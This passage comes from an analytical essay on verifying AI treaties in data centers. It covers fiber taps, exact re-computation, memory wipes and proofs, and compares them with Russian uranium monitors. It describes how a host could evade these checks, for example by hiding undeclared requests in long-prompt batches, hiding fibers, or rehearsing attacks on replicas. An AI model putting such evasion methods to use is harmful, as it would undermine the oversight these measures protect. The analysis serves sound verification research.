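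*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) tested whether these differences are random. Repeated runs on unmodified software matched to the last bit when they used the same chip type, model weights, software versions, division of work among chips and batch size. Runs on different physical chips of the same type also matched. Runs of some models with weights compressed to integers did not always match, because one piece of their software added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

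Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA chip types on an ordinary processor. For a model with 4 billion weights, it reproduced every intermediate value he compared, including 71 million in one part of the model. The monitoring party might therefore be able to check the host's work without using the same type of chip. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 average requests a day would take about three large server processors, and a much heavier audit about 275. He says both figures should probably be multiplied by at least ten, which would raise them to at least 30 and 2,750 or so.

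With exact re-computation, changes made to the answers to leak data could no longer be passed off as rounding differences. It could also expose some hidden work, because when the host slips an undeclared request into a batch, the rounding of the other answers usually changes. But Cankaya found that this effect disappeared when the chip was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, and he cites a usage study in which the average prompt had about 5,400. So a chip reading a prompt of ordinary length could process an undeclared request at the same time without changing the rounding. When the chip was writing answers, the effect was more reliable for longer texts.

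A more serious limitation is that the tests covered only inference. Some training software adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Deterministic versions exist, but Cankaya did not test them. The strongest evidence for re-computation therefore does not yet apply to the training runs that a cap would restrict. Cankaya also wrote or co-wrote the overview and the tap design, so there has been little independent checking.

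Zero-knowledge proofs, which let the host show that it did a computation correctly without revealing the data, could eventually replace the audit room. In one test cited in the overview, proving a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens took an A100 chip 803 seconds. A hundred chips could make about 11,000 such proofs a day, enough to detect cheating on 0.03 percent of requests. The proofs do not yet reproduce a chip's rounding, so the overview treats them as a fallback.

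#### Wiping memory

Hidden work also needs somewhere to store its results. In a memory wipe, the host fills a machine's memory with random data, and the monitoring party asks for randomly chosen pieces of it under a time limit. If the host had kept other data there, it would have to fetch the missing pieces from another device and would answer too slowly.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports first experiments on NVIDIA's H200 chips. Amodo estimates that a full wipe of a newer GB200 system would take about 24 hours, mostly because disks are slow to write, and that skipping the disks would cut this to about 43 minutes. A weekly wipe without disks would take up about 0.4 percent of the machine's time, and a weekly full wipe about 14 percent. The overview's target is for the whole system to cost less than 10 percent of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent, so frequent full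 wipes look too expensive. Removing the disks from the sealed units, or giving the monitoring party control of them, might be cheaper, but customers' files and model copies would still need to be stored somewhere.

### The Russian procedure in a data center

Even a tap that worked perfectly in the laboratory would have to be installed in someone else's building. The Americans demonstrated the blend-down monitors at their own plant, Russian agencies certified them, trained plant workers installed them, and a joint committee accepted them.

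The demonstration is the easiest part to adapt to data centers. Cankaya and colleagues think one AI server, one FPGA-based tap and one verification server would represent a larger system well. The host's engineers could practice on this setup, as the Novouralsk staff did at Paducah. But a host could also build a replica and rehearse attacks in secret, as the overview notes, and a flaw found on the replica might be exploitable at every site.

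Russian specialists had 30 days to inspect the crates, but no inspection can prove that a modern chip has no hidden functions, so certification would have to rely on the host checking the tap's output. The host would receive a copy of every hash. It could also pass the tap's signal through its own relay, which would remove any hidden modulation by turning the light into electricity and back into light. The tap's maker would then get a copy of what the relay sent, to check that the host changed nothing. Either side could remove a splitter for laboratory examination on very short notice.

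This could shorten the paperwork, because the host would not have to understand everything inside the tap. Cankaya wants deployment to take weeks or months. The paperwork at Novouralsk took far longer, partly because the regulator had not yet written its rule on foreign equipment. A government that expects to host taps could write such a rule before it signs an agreement.

The host's own workers could fit the taps, but the monitoring party would have to know that no cable bypassed them. At a uranium blending tee it had three pipes to watch, but an optical fiber is less than a millimeter thick, and MIRI warns that someone could hide one inside practically any solid object. The overview lists secure installation of the taps as an unsolved problem, along with their power supply, since a power cable can also carry data.

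A joint acceptance committee would still make sense. In Russia, the engineers took background readings with the pipes empty. The nearest equivalent in a data center would be a full memory wipe before monitoring began, so that both sides knew what the machines contained. The committee could then send known traffic through each tap and check that everyone calculated the same hashes.

#### Machines that keep changing

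The Russian model fits data centers least well after acceptance. The flow monitor at Seversk needed no maintenance in its first months, and the pipes around it stayed the same. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. Each repair could bring a person and a new part into a sealed unit.

Software changes too. When Cankaya compared two versions of NVIDIA's software, the model's internal values differed by 1 to 5 percent. The audit room would therefore need every version in use, and the rounding program would need a new profile for each new type of chip. Negotiated annexes like those for the Russian plants could not keep up with daily repairs. The parties would have to certify a procedure for making changes rather than a fixed set of equipment. The procedure would cover who checks a replacement part and when the unit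 is wiped and sealed again.

#### When the records do not match

Exact re-computation has no margin of error like that of the Russian flow monitor, because a result either matches or does not. But an honest host will sometimes log the wrong batch size. If one record in a million had this error and the monitoring party opened 3,200 records a day, a mismatch would appear about once every ten months. If one record in a thousand had it, about three mismatches would appear each day, and the monitoring party could not distinguish carelessness from a host falsifying a thousandth of its work.

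The overview calls for trial runs to learn which false alarms are typical, and for agreed steps that disclose increasing amounts of information until the parties can attribute a mismatch to error or malice. It leaves the design of those steps to diplomats. At Novouralsk, the dispute over mismatches was still unresolved after the equipment was installed on the pipes, which is a good reason to agree on how to handle them before installing a data-center meter.

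#### Private owners and a possible way in

In Russia, one ministry controlled the uranium blending plants and profited from the sale. But many AI data centers belong to companies, whose customers never agreed to any treaty. A government could sign the agreement while a company bore the risk of having its model stolen.

Companies would reasonably worry that a tap gives an intruder a way in. A glass splitter cannot alter the traffic it copies, but it also cannot clean it. The device that Cankaya and colleagues designed can do both because it sits directly in the path of the traffic. In the usual layout, it would come after the point where the data center decrypts customers' requests, so an attacker who took it over could read them. The host could keep the traffic encrypted and store the keys for later audits, but it would then have to protect the keys too.

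Cankaya reports that the Berkeley workshop's attendees, about 40 people, discussed this danger in detail. They thought moving confidential data into the audit facility would be a key challenge. They also found a possible conflict with requirements for encrypted traffic under Security Level 5, a standard of protection against the most capable states.

#### Reciprocity and payment

Reciprocity would probably matter more than it did in the uranium deal. Russia rarely used its right to visit American plants, perhaps because it had less to check there. In an agreement between two AI powers, each would have taps in the other's data centers. A government that reacted harshly to an ambiguous mismatch could expect the same treatment in return. This balance would be weaker if one country had many more data centers than the other.

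The cost of the equipment looks like a smaller problem. MIRI estimates that its side-channel kit would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for every eight racks, which cost about $32 million. With 72 chips in a rack, the 100-megawatt site would need about 124 kits, costing $4 million to $19 million in total. The estimate is based on three weeks of research, without a prototype, and excludes the cost of guards. Inspections could cost more than the kits, because tearing down ten racks to look for hidden parts would disassemble or destroy about $40 million worth of hardware.

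It is harder to see what would persuade a host to consent. The United States was Russia's customer and could offer an advance on purchases it was going to make anyway. An AI agreement has no such buyer. The United States does restrict sales of advanced chips to more than a dozen countries, and Baker and colleagues suggest that if it could verify how buyers used the chips, it might replace some of those bans with narrower rules. Access to chips would then be the host's reward, as sanctions relief was Iran's, and a later government could likewise withdraw it.

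### Is a tap a narrow meter?

A critic could fairly object that this meter is not narrow. A tap on every fiber of a data center records far more than a camera on a blending tee does. The host also has to keep the traffic, or be able to regenerate it, for as long as the agreement requires. Someone who broke into that archive would find both customers' requests and the model's answers.

The host keeps the recordings, and the monitoring party receives hashes that it cannot read and a short verdict on each sample. A tap therefore sends less information out of the building than the Russian flow monitor, which reported how much uranium was moving every minute. The host also sees every outgoing signal, a safeguard that the published accounts of the Russian monitors do not describe.

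This answers the objection about ordinary operation, but it protects the host differently than a gamma-ray detector does. A detector can't be reprogrammed to read a company's files, whereas the audit room runs software. The overview lists the ability to re-examine old records with newer programs as an advantage, but it also means a host might consent to one set of questions and later face another. Cankaya answers that a program would run only after both sides had signed it, which gives the host a veto.

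The host would need that veto because even a short answer can be revealing. One proposed AI inspector replies only True, False, Unsure or Error, which is at most two bits per answer. At 3,200 samples a day, the answers would total at most 800 bytes, far too little to steal a model. But one bit is enough to reveal whether a particular customer had asked about a merger, so the host would have to control what the auditors ask as well as the length of the answers. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that careless verification could expose secrets and concentrate power, and they want strict limits on its scope.

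The monitoring party also gives something up, because hashes, unlike the American readings from Russia, are evidence only while the host is willing to reveal the data behind them. If a host left the agreement and deleted its archive, the monitoring party would know little more than that something had passed through the fibers. The IAEA had a similar problem with the sealed readings at Natanz.

A tap of this kind records broadly even though its output is narrow, so calling it a narrow meter hides how much the host has to rely on rules and guards. However, no instrument that senses less has come close to working for promises about which model ran or what it did. The parties must therefore choose between this design and promises simple enough for a cruder meter to check, such as a cap on a site's total power.

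Nobody has yet had to make that choice under a treaty. Cankaya and colleagues describe their tap as preparation for "potential" agreements, and the overview has to assume that Washington and Beijing want one. A nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, initiated the Berkeley workshop. Baker and colleagues say the field still needs government research funding and pilot programs, and they expect that cheaters could get around taps and sensors until engineers have made substantial progress. In the meantime, they say, governments could start with whistleblower programs and staff interviews, which need little preparation. Workshop participants disagreed on whether a proven system would change leaders' decisions, and they found essentially no researchers in China working on verification for an AI treaty.
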